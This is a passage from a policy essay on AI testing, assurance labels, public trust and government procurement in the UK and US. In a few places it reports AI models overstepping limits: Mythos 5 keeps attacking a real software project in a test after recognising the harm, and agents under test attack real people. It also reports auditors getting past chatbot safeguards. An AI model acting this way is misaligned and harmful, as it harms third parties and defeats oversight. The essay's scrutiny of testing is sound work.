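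In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's executives pointed out that the voluntary process did not exist yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* recounts. By July, the companies needed the government's approval for their lists of early partners, according to a CNBC report described in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

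A White House official denied this, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*). That was formally correct for OpenAI, which received a request, not an order. But the request came two weeks after officials had shown Anthropic what they could do without one, and a company in OpenAI's position would be reckless to refuse.

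The administration's best defence is that it is reasonable to quickly stop a model that can break into networks when somebody has found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic strengthened those safeguards, and the whole affair took less than three weeks. UK AISI could not have achieved that, because it can only advise.

The American government's power to block a launch gives companies more reason to share as little as possible with its testers, or to share late. A company that shows its model to UK AISI risks only the consequences of a warning, whereas American officials can also stop the launch, under criteria the company has not seen and without having to give reasons. Medicines regulators can also stop a product, but they publish their requirements and explain their refusals.

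### Budgets, credits and careers

CAISSI's $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of UK AISI's funding, according to the Associated Press, and that comparison predates the extra £120 million (about $160 million) for UK AISI in the October Budget. Even spread over four years, the new money alone would be about four times CAISSI's annual budget each year.

A poorly funded tester depends on the companies for much of what it needs. CAISI already relies on Scale AI for its chemistry test. It has also been the industry's main point of contact in the government since 2025, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Its staff are therefore expected to help the same companies whose models they check for faults. OpenAI has asked for the centre to have more money and responsibility, perhaps because it finds the centre a lenient examiner, or only because it would rather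 deal with civilian scientists than with security agencies. Both explanations fit what happened in June.

UK AISI is funded by taxpayers, so it avoids the conflict of interest that private assessors have because their clients choose and pay them. A company that dislikes the institute's findings cannot cut its budget, though the company can stop submitting models for testing. Ministers could cut the budget, and no act of Parliament protects the institute from them. The institute is part of the Cabinet Office, which is also responsible for getting the public sector to adopt AI.

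Parliament is supposed to oversee both ministers and the institute, but has not always found this easy. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when Parliament was not sitting.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered Britain's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. By comparison, the government is putting £100 million of its own into a national AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

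The headline figure overstates the gift. The credits are valued at list price, so they cost the companies less than £200 million to provide. They can be spent only on the companies' own models, and "up to" means the total could be lower. They could still do a lot of good, since researchers looking for signs of a new disease in large amounts of data would otherwise have to pay for the computing.

The credits do not pay for UK AISI's tests, but UK AISI tests the same two companies' models for their usefulness to people making biological weapons. If British biosecurity comes to rely on those models, ministers will have a reason not to publish a damning report. Governments manage similar conflicts elsewhere by keeping buyers and regulators apart, as when the NHS buys medicines from companies that the MHRA regulates. Publishing the terms of the credits would help too, especially if the companies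 committed to them for several years, because yearly renewal would give the donors much more influence.

Testers who are independent of the companies would still be exposed to foreign governments' decisions. A British laboratory that had built its work on Fable 5 would have lost access to it on 12 June because of a decision in Washington. Keeping a second supplier or a downloadable model in reserve would be prudent.

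Finally, testers depend on experts, most of whom work for AI companies, used to, or might want to. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, accepted a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and planned to keep chairing ARIA, the state agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. In a letter to Narayan dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September (Business and Trade Committee, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

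ARIA does not test models, so the affair did not affect UK AISI's findings. It does show how scrutiny can work, because the appointment was public and MPs objected within days. A rule that made officials wait before joining a company they had dealt with would catch such cases earlier. It would also make hiring harder for an institute that recruits from a small pool, because every recruit would have to accept limits on their next job.

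### Has cooperation bought more than a law could?

Defenders of the voluntary system can reply, with good evidence, that it has given testers deeper access to the product than any AI law so far. In the tests that UK AISI published on 1 December, OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange. A tester with only the public version would have met refusals. The institute had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. De Zoete had expected the test to stay useful for much longer.

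European officials did worse at getting access, even with the AI Act behind them. In April it was unclear whether the EU's AI Office had any access to Mythos, and Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's research exemption, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

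The comparison is a little unfair to the law, since the Commission could not enforce its powers over these models until August 2026. But the kind of British law supporters want, requiring tests before sale, would not have helped with Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was not selling that model in Britain. Such a law would have mattered for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which the companies launched to the public while the White House's request still stood.

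Defenders also have to show that a tester who depends on goodwill will publish bad news. UK AISI has a respectable record on this. Its October findings showed that Mythos 5 had kept attacking a real software project during a test even after recognising that it could harm a real person, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The institute also discloses its own mistakes. Its report on Zero Energy acknowledged that a badly configured router had given the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

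Some alarming results can help the company, however. A finding that a model can break into a well-defended network worries the public but also advertises the model's abilities. A finding that a model disobeys its operator has no such benefit, so publishing one is better evidence of a tester's independence. There is little evidence that Anthropic was retaliating when it withheld Mythos 5.1 only weeks after UK AISI first published its account of Mythos 5's misconduct. The White House's request also explains that decision, and Anthropic went on to publish its own unfavourable analysis of Mythos 5 in October.

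UK AISI has not publicly faced the harder case of finding a serious fault in a model days before a profitable launch and publishing it even though the company disagreed. Readers of its reports cannot tell whether such disputes have never arisen or were settled in private, because the institute reports to the developer first and publishes only some of what it finds.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, has shown that a tester can examine chatbots without their makers' cooperation. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the safeguards on each chatbot in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The GAO published the companies' written replies with its report. It agreed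 with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to produce statistically significant results or rank the products.

These tests were much shallower than UK AISI's and came after the products were on sale. But no company could refuse them, because the GAO used the same products as everyone else, and the White House could not stop them, because the GAO works for Congress. UK AISI, or a separate body, could do the same cheaply by regularly buying ordinary subscriptions and publishing what it found. A developer that withheld its next model could then delay scrutiny only until launch.

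### How aviation and medicines bodies do it

American crash testing already works much like the GAO's audit. The road safety agency tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards, as the Associated Press pointed out. The agency buys many of the cars from ordinary dealers, so manufacturers can't specially prepare them.

Medicines regulators get access to companies because they control whether drugs can be sold. A company must submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and win approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. The FDA can also inspect factories, and a company that refuses to let inspectors in breaks the law. Company fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human medicines, and critics have complained for decades that these fees make the agency too eager to please the industry.

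The FDA's reliance on industry fees is still safer than it sounds, because the law fixes how the fees work, companies pay whether or not their drugs are approved, and they have no other agency to apply to. UK AISI is publicly funded, so companies have no control over its budget, but any company can withdraw the institute's access to its systems. The experience of medicines regulation suggests that access matters more than the source of funding. A regulator can take industry fees and stay independent if companies need its decision, but even a well-funded institute has nothing to examine if companies stay away.

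Aviation shows that compulsory access can also fail. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a modern aircraft and lets some of the manufacturers' own employees do much of the work on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing increased the power of an automatic system that could push the nose down, and important FAA staff did not learn of the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then gave the FAA tighter control over the manufacturers' employees who act for it. Before the crashes, the FAA had all the legal power it needed to find out about the system, but it lacked staff of its own who knew the aircraft well enough to ask. UK AISI's budget at least pays for in-house experts on AI.

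Aviation also separates the body that approves aircraft from the one that investigates crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can publicly blame the FAA, and often has. AI has no such investigator. When agents under test at UK AISI attacked real people and organisations in July 2026, the institute and the company that had built most of the agents' behaviour investigated the incident themselves.

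## Does assurance raise public trust, and should that be the aim?

The British theory works only if people learn of the checks, believe them, and then use AI more than they otherwise would. Hospital patients, for example, may never hear of a test, even if the tester is independent, skilled and candid. Surveys can show how wary people are, but to find out whether a certificate changes that, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others, and compare their answers.

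### Trust in AI, in companies and in governments

DSIT (2026) questioned 30,698 adults across the UK between November 2025 and March 2026 for its Public Engagement Survey. It picked addresses at random, and about a fifth of the adults living there replied, so people with an interest in technology may be over-represented.

Among respondents, 74 percent worried about inaccurate information, 69 percent about privacy and security, and 63 percent about job losses. Only 3 percent had no concerns. Most were not hostile to AI, though: when DSIT asked them to rate its effect on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), 58 percent chose a score between 4 and 7. In DSIT's older tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), 43 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33 percent a negative one, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive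 about AI*. The two questions are too different to show whether opinion has since become more negative.

For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025 and found that 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. They had asked similar questions in 17 of those countries before ChatGPT came out, and since then use of AI had risen there and trust had fallen.

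A question about "trusting AI" can mean trusting the software, the company that sells it or the government that is supposed to oversee it. DSIT asked about each organisation separately, which gives a much clearer picture of whom people trust.

| Who | Trust to do what | A great deal or a fair amount of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | Keep personal data safe | 75% |
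| NHS | Keep personal data safe | 73% |
| Government departments | Keep personal data safe | 60% |
| Big technology companies | Keep personal data safe | 35% |
| Social media companies | Keep personal data safe | 18% |
| University scientists | Give accurate information about science and technology | 75% |
| Ministers and MPs | Give accurate information about science and technology | 38% |

A patient probably thinks of a discharge letter as coming from the hospital, which benefits from the NHS's 73 percent, and not from the technology company behind the model. The table also suggests that ministers are poor messengers for their own programme. Doctors would do better, since about half of people aged 75 to 84 chose a GP or other health professional when asked how they liked to hear about developments in science and health.

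Ignorance alone does not explain distrust of companies. In a 2025 Pew survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 59 percent of Americans and 55 percent of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Trust in government to regulate AI is harder to measure, because many pollsters ask whether people want rules, and someone can want a law while doubting the ministers who would write it. In DSIT's survey, 80 percent agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes Ada Lovelace Institute polling in which 89 percent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Both proposals are easy to agree with. In April 2026, Opinium asked about a trade-off in a poll for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College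 London. Two-thirds still wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

People also differ on who should check AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favour of outside audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both companies' own assessments and direct government testing. When researchers asked Swiss adults who should award a label for trustworthy AI, 49 percent named the government, 37 percent a non-governmental organisation and 5 percent a company. A British quality mark that relied on the government's name might therefore reassure fewer Americans than Swiss people.

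### What happens when researchers add a label

People readily predict that a certificate would sway them, as 67 percent of business leaders did in the survey that BSI cites. In another survey, about 71 percent of investors who had used automated financial advisers said that certification was very important when choosing an adviser. In experiments, certificates have mattered less than these answers suggest.

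The Swiss question about who should award a label comes from an early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023). In it, 302 adults, matched to the census by age and gender, rated their trust in imaginary AI systems from 0 to 100, then rated the same systems again after seeing a Swiss label for digital services. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnosis, hiring and loans, and from 67 to 73 for route planning, music and price comparison.

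The rise is real but modest, and the study's design probably inflated it. Participants rated each system twice and could see what had changed in between, so they could guess what the researchers were looking for. The change also varied so much from person to person that many probably changed their ratings very little. About 14 percent said a label would not make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 6 percent would rather use an AI without one. The foundation that owns the label paid for part of the sample but had no part in the research.

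*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who already trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted a seal for mathematical verification, which was also the one they understood least.

Some of the same researchers then ran a stricter test. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser. One group was offered an automated adviser, FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second group was told that FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know for its car inspections. A third was told that mathematical methods had proved FinBot would respect their preferences, and a fourth was offered a human adviser.

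Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for plain FinBot, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The study was large enough to make a big undetected effect unlikely, and a rough calculation from these figures puts any gain at about a tenth of a point at most. People handed over slightly more money on average to the certified version (€54,000) and the proven version (€56,000) than to plain FinBot (€52,000), but differences that small could easily be due to chance. People who saw the proof felt that they understood the adviser better, though the researchers had explained very little about how it worked.

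The best evidence on the other side comes from three experiments with fictional AI systems in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). The largest had 846 participants, nearly all in the UK. Some participants saw a system with a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI, and others saw the same system without the label. On a seven-point scale, the label raised belief in the system's competence from 4.27 to 5.06 and willingness to use it from 3.40 to 4.04. The scale's midpoint is 4, so average willingness was slightly below neutral without the label and about neutral with it. The effect was about the same for a system that screened job applicants as for one that recommended songs.

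Two differences in wording seem to explain why a label worked in Britain and a certificate failed in Germany better than the issuer's reputation does, since TÜV is famous and the British participants had never heard of the foundation behind their label. De Almeida and colleagues told everyone in the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label", which makes a missing label look like a bad sign. Most products without a certificate do not advertise the fact. Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate covered standards and procedures and did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. That honest explanation may have removed the certificate's effect. If so, assurance bodies may have to choose between raising trust as much as possible and explaining the limits of their certificates clearly.

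The British experiment also found that people who had seen a labelled system were 0.29 points less willing to use a second, unlabelled system than people who had seen no label. The label had raised willingness to use the first system by 0.64 points. If the same loss applied to every rival, certifying one product alongside three uncertified ones would reduce total willingness to use AI. A careful start-up that couldn't yet afford a certificate would lose customers along with the careless firms.

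Labels can also change opinions without changing behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings of increasing severity on a chatbot that flatters its users, with 2,610 participants. The stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers, but the warnings had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. Certificates recommend a system rather than warn against it, so they may work differently, but the result is a good reason to measure people's behaviour as well as their stated trust.

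These participants all judged imaginary products or short exchanges. The researchers did not follow anyone through months of seeing the same mark on real services, which is how people learned to rely on, say, a safety mark on a plug.

### Does distrust hold back adoption?

AI use in Britain has spread despite the worries. DSIT found that 59 percent of adults had used generative AI, which writes text or makes images, in the previous three months. Of those users, 75 percent used it at least weekly.

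If 74 percent of adults worry about accuracy and 59 percent use generative AI, at least 33 percent of adults (74 + 59 − 100) must do both. More than half of users therefore worry about the accuracy of what they use, and the true share could be much higher.

Among people who had not used it, the most common reason was a preference for doing things without AI, at 44 percent. Another 33 percent worried about privacy or security, 32 percent felt they didn't know enough, and 31 percent feared it might be inaccurate, with some people giving more than one reason. Non-users are 41 percent of adults, so fear of inaccuracy puts off roughly one adult in eight. That is a lot of people, but a certificate would do little to persuade the larger number who prefer to do things without AI.

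Use of generative AI varies with age and education. At least three-quarters of adults under 45 had used it, compared with 18 percent of those aged 75 to 84. Among people with degrees, 75 percent had used it, compared with 19 percent of people with no qualifications. The patients most likely to receive discharge letters are therefore among the least likely to have used a chatbot, and a label full of terms such as "robustness" would mean very little to them.

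Distrust seems to affect what people use AI for, and how much, more than whether they use it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42 percent of people deliberately limit their use, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security. Deltapoll interviewed 2,055 adults in June for the survey (Responsible AI UK, 2026). In DSIT's survey, 58 percent of users had written or edited documents with AI, but only 16 percent had used it for legal or financial problems. Some of the other users may have had no such problems, but caution would produce the same pattern.

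Whose trust affects adoption depends on the setting. Someone using a chatbot at home can stop at any time. A hospital can buy the letter tool without its patients' trust, at least until they complain. Tausch and colleagues think that professional buyers might respond to evidence that the public ignores. AI scribes fall in between. If clinicians ask for consent, as most people in Healthwatch England's poll wanted, every patient can refuse, so patients' trust directly affects adoption.

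Trust may often follow use, although ministers assume that it comes first. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research in many countries, found that people with more experience of AI tend to trust it more. This is only a correlation, and people who trust AI are also more likely to try it. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people's trust seemed to depend mostly on a responsible authority and on their own experience. The FinBot experiment provides firmer evidence about experience. Tausch and colleagues told half of their participants that the investment had gained 10 percent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 percent a year. Trust afterwards differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect and far larger than any effect of the certificate.

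This doesn't fit easily with the global finding that trust fell as use rose. Both can be true if people come to trust the tool they use every day while worrying more about what AI is doing to everyone else. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* describes people who report good personal experiences with AI but still worry about its effects on society. Certifying the letter tool would do nothing to ease that worry, which is about jobs, fake videos and who controls the technology.

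### O'Neill's objection to the aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that raising trust is the wrong aim, and she has refined the argument since. Trusting a swindler is a mistake, so more trust is not good in itself. The aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and no one else, which means trust ought to fall in some cases.

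O'Neill also argues that trust is always trust to do something. A patient can reasonably trust a hospital to set a broken leg but not to keep records private. A pollster who asks whether people trust "AI" gets an average over cancer scans, chatbots and job filters, and no minister could say whether that average should be higher. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, avoided this problem by asking about eight uses separately. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, which describes the November 2024 fieldwork, explains that attitudes vary with the application.

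O'Neill also noticed that people who tell pollsters they distrust an institution often keep relying on it, much as British users do with chatbots. She is sceptical of audits because an organisation can end up working to satisfy its auditors instead of the people it serves. It can also publish far more than anyone can use. People need evidence that helps them judge whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable at a particular job.

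This calls for a different test of the assurance programmes. Researchers would take two letter-writing tools, one that rarely leaves out an allergy and one that often does, have assessors examine both, and see whether people then rely more on the first and less on the second. None of the label experiments did this. They used fictional AI systems with no actual quality, so a rise in trust could not be deserved or undeserved.

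### How a weak label could hurt patients

Suppose the letter tool leaves out an allergy in 1 percent of letters, and the hospital sends 10,000 letters a year. That makes 100 dangerous drafts. If doctors read 90 percent of the drafts carefully and catch 80 percent of the missing allergies in those, they catch 72, and 28 dangerous letters reach patients.

Now the supplier earns a quality mark for its risk procedures, with no change to the tool. Doctors relax and read only 60 percent of the drafts carefully. They catch 48 missing allergies, and 52 letters go out with the error. The mark has nearly doubled the number of patients at risk. Certification would have had to cut the tool's error rate from 1 percent to about 0.54 percent to leave patients no worse off.

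The numbers are invented, but people do misread marks in this way. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that certified an online shop's business and security practices. Consumers took it as a sign that the products were good. Some of the people Scharowski et al. interviewed worried that a label without accuracy figures could produce "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees understood the label's phrase "fair user interaction" as its designers intended.

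With a simple pass mark, patients also cannot tell whether a tool without the mark failed the assessment or its maker never applied. Scharowski et al. suggest adding measures of performance to the label. For the letter tool, the label could include the line "left out an allergy in 4 of the last 10,000 letters", though the supplier would prefer a logo.

### The case for building trust anyway

Defenders of trust-building can accept most of this and still think O'Neill's aim is too demanding, because hardly anyone has time to judge the evidence about every product they use. Without a reliable certificate, people will judge by unreliable signals, such as how fluent a chatbot sounds. A certificate only needs to be a better guide than those signals to be useful.

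Misplaced distrust also harms people. If staff refuse to use a letter tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do, patients get worse letters. The Tony Blair Institute argues for building public trust to speed up adoption. It cites surveys in which people felt more positive about AI with a well-defined purpose and a tangible benefit, such as assessing the risk of cancer. Explaining such a benefit accurately gives people a reason to trust the system without manipulating them.

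This reply is convincing for tools that have been shown to work. It fails when ministers or suppliers promote trust before they have the evidence, because they cannot yet know whether the public's caution is mistaken. The label experiments tempt governments to promote trust first, since a well-designed logo costs much less than 3,000 clean test letters.

O'Neill's suggestions are less demanding than her critics suppose. She has pointed out that a shop that accepts returns without argument gives customers a good reason to trust it, because it has made itself vulnerable to them. A supplier could similarly agree to pay whenever a letter leaves out an allergy that was in the record. Patients would not need to understand the tool, and a supplier with an unreliable tool could not afford to make that promise.

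### When something goes wrong in public

In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of Covid-19, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust teachers' predicted A-level grades. The model lowered nearly 40 percent of them. Students protested, and ministers dropped the model's grades four days after publishing them. In Australia, an automated scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients based on a faulty calculation, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million. Neither system used a foundation model, or anything that most engineers would now call AI, but the public had no particular reason to care about the difference.

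Psychologists have long found that bad events affect people more than good ones, and the FinBot experiment fits the pattern. Before participants heard how the investment had gone, they rated the advisers' dependability at 4.50 out of 7 on average. Those who then heard it had succeeded gave an average of 4.91, and those who heard it had failed gave 3.42. The drop after failure was more than twice the rise after success, even though the annual loss was much smaller than the annual gain. A certificate didn't clearly reduce or increase the drop. Participants had also heard that market conditions were partly responsible, so some of the change in trust was a response to luck.

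Good work by AI often goes unnoticed. A patient whose discharge letter is correct may never learn that software drafted it, and so gains no reason to trust the software. But a patient harmed by a bad letter will ask how it came about, and so may a journalist. When DSIT asked people how they preferred to hear about developments in science and health, 59 percent chose television or radio news, which does not report correct discharge letters.

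Failures don't always outweigh good experiences, though. Only about half of the people who used the government's digital services told DSIT they had met no problems, yet 82 percent reported a positive experience. Slow processes and forgotten passwords are irritating, but users can usually put them right. In the A-level and Robodebt cases, by contrast, people had to fight to change serious judgements that a computer had made about them. An easy way to correct a bad letter might therefore protect trust in the tool better than a certificate.

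The hospital's weekly check of 50 letters would also help here if it published the results. After a bad letter made the news, the hospital's managers could show how many letters staff had checked, how many were wrong and what they had changed. Reporters could use those figures to judge whether the mistake was rare. A hospital that had only displayed a quality mark would have to explain why the mark had not prevented the error.

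## Does government buying change what suppliers sell?

The hospital protects its own patients by rereading 50 letters a week. Ministers also hoped that public contracts would spread safer practice through the market to customers who had never asked for it.

Suppose the hospital refuses to sign until the supplier fixes a fault that makes the letter tool skip allergies typed in as free text. The supplier could send a document telling doctors to watch for the fault, repair only the hospital's copy, or repair the tool for all its customers, including a private clinic that has never noticed the problem. Only the last would show that government buying changes what suppliers sell.

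Researchers could measure the effect of government buying by tracking the products sold to customers who made no demands. Suppose an AI tool's error rate at private clinics falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent after the NHS sets a condition for buying it. Over the same period, the error rate of similar tools from firms that don't sell to the NHS falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent because the underlying models have improved. The condition then accounts for roughly 0.4 points of the 0.6-point fall. No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI products, so the best evidence comes from older schemes for computer security, buildings and cloud services.

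### Three older schemes

Since October 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic computer security certificate, for certain central government contracts, such as those that involve personal data. The certificate covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user accounts and protection against malicious software. At the basic level a company assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors test the company's systems.

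The government commissioned and published Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to Computer Weekly, the consultants polled 606 respondents and found that certified organisations expected more damage from an attack than never-certified organisations did. DSIT took this as a sign that certified organisations were better informed. They may be, but firms that already worry about attacks are also more likely to apply for certification.

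The most impressive figure comes from insurers. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim than those without the certificate. Clark added that organisations which require the certificate of their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers, which is closer to the question here because it concerns what buyers demand. But a firm that gets certified probably also trains its staff and keeps backups, and neither comparison separates the effect of the certificate from the effect of those habits. The 92 percent gap is unlikely to come from the habits alone, but nobody knows how much of it does.

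The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that ministers were celebrating while cyberattacks were at record highs. This is a weak objection because only about 3 percent of British businesses follow the scheme, according to government surveys. Even if the certificate prevented 92 percent of those firms' losses, the national total would fall by less than 3 percent. The low share does count against procurement, because after ten years of a government requirement, the great majority of firms that don't need the certificate for a contract do not have it.

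When firms do get the certificate, the benefit extends beyond one contract. A company usually has one network, so updating its laptops to win government work protects every customer's data. But the certificate covers only the company's computers, so a fully certified supplier could still sell a letter-writing tool that leaves out allergies.

Green building provides the best evidence that government buying changes what suppliers sell. Some Californian cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet LEED, the rating system that Papakonstantinou and colleagues want to imitate for AI, but did not require this of private developers. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, found that private developers adopted LEED more in these cities than in similar cities without the rule. According to NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*,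 local suppliers also invested in green building expertise.

That second finding probably explains the first. Before the rule, few clients wanted a LEED rating, so architects had little reason to learn the standard and developers had few experienced architects to hire. After it, an architect could learn LEED at the city's expense while designing a public library, then use it on an office block the next year at little extra cost.

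Cities that pass green rules may already have greener developers. An experiment would remove that problem, while matching them with similar cities only reduces it. The study also measured how many developers adopted the LEED rating, and researchers have long disagreed about how much energy LEED buildings save. A procurement rule could therefore spread a label faster than it improves results.

The American government's approval programme for cloud services, FedRAMP, is the closest of the three to AI, since agencies mostly reach AI models through the cloud. A supplier goes through one security assessment, which other agencies can reuse. That should save everyone money, but approval has often taken a year or more and cost suppliers hundreds of thousands of dollars. Unlike a company of twelve people, a large company can spread that cost over dozens of contracts.

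According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, OpenAI and Anthropic sold to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for their own approval. Small suppliers need this route even more, so the approval requirement, which was meant to raise standards, also made agencies and start-ups more dependent on a few very large firms.

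Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for government customers, with stricter requirements. Some of the security work surely reaches their ordinary customers, because the same companies build both. But keeping the clouds separate also means that the companies can make improvements for the government without making them for everyone else.

### What carries over to AI

Whether government requirements change what suppliers sell to other customers depends largely on the cost of making a separate version for the government. Architects who learn the LEED green building standard for government projects still know it when they work for private clients, and a small firm won't run a secure network for government work and a less secure one for everything else. A cloud company, however, can afford to run a separate cloud for the government if the contracts are large enough.

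Training a leading foundation model costs so much that no developer would want to do it twice, so if a government persuaded a developer to train out a weakness, other customers would probably get the better model too. But a developer can cheaply change a model's instructions, filters, logs and terms of use for one customer, and most of the conditions a public buyer can put in a contract concern those parts. A condition about data storage or audit trails may help the buyer a lot without ever benefiting a private clinic that uses the same model.

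The lesson about expertise applies well to AI. Someone who has learned to test letter tools for the NHS can also test them for a private clinic, just as the library's architect can also design offices. This supports Britain's decision to develop a profession of AI assessors, provided that public bodies give them work.

The letter tool lacks two features of the green-building case, though. A trained person can check a building against LEED's published list, and the building stays much the same afterwards, whereas a supplier can change the model behind the letter tool overnight. Cities are also important clients for local architects. The NHS is similarly important to the firm that makes the letter tool, but not to the American company that makes the model inside it.

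### How public bodies and banks buy AI now

U.S. city governments buy most of their AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports interviews with employees of seven cities. All seven cities were using purchased AI for jobs such as communicating with residents, helping the police and supporting official decisions. Five had no capacity to develop their own.

City employees repeatedly told the interviewers that AI had to go through the same purchasing process as everything else, under rules and habits that long predated it. Those rules determine when the city makes its important decisions, who has a say and which qualities it scores. If the process has no step for asking about error rates, the city will not ask, however good its published AI principles are. Some of the cities had begun to adapt the process, but a city with nobody who could build an alternative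 is still in a poor position to tell a vendor that its product isn't good enough.

British central government has similar trouble. When the National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in 2023, 70 percent described skills as a barrier to adopting AI. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28 percent of central government's computer systems were outdated. This matters for procurement because many faults appear when a tool uses the buyer's own records, and a supplier can't easily test against a system that few people still understand.

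The same committee found that departments had published only 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025, although the government had made them compulsory. A hospital or council that wanted to learn from another public body's purchase therefore had few records to consult. Departments that don't meet this requirement will also find it awkward to enforce their own requirements on suppliers.

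Banks and insurers ought to be better buyers because they have money and specialist lawyers, and their regulators expect them to understand their models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, covered 196 firms, 86 percent of which use AI.

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had developed, but 24 percent did so for systems from outside suppliers. For the systems they bought, most relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all the AI systems that firms reported but 53 percent of the ones that mattered most to the business, so firms rely on vendors more where a mistake would do more damage.

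The 24 percent may be less alarming than it looks, because a bank that carefully tests a model's outputs can manage without knowing how the model produces them. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants argued that nobody can fully understand the inner workings of a complex AI model, and that firms should put more effort into testing, monitoring and limiting what systems can do. But the survey also found that firms did much less checking after deployment than before it, so many seem to lack both the understanding and the monitoring.

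The firms are at least negotiating for better terms, which Lewis Silkin says include audit rights, openness about training data and limitations, and control over model updates. Control over updates looks the hardest to win. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of the group, which the Bank co-chairs, discussing vendors that change their products at short notice and leave customers with limited control. A hospital that asks for 30 days' notice of a new model will probably have the same difficulty, because the developer sets the schedule and the letter tool's supplier only follows it.

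### When the buyer wants fewer limits

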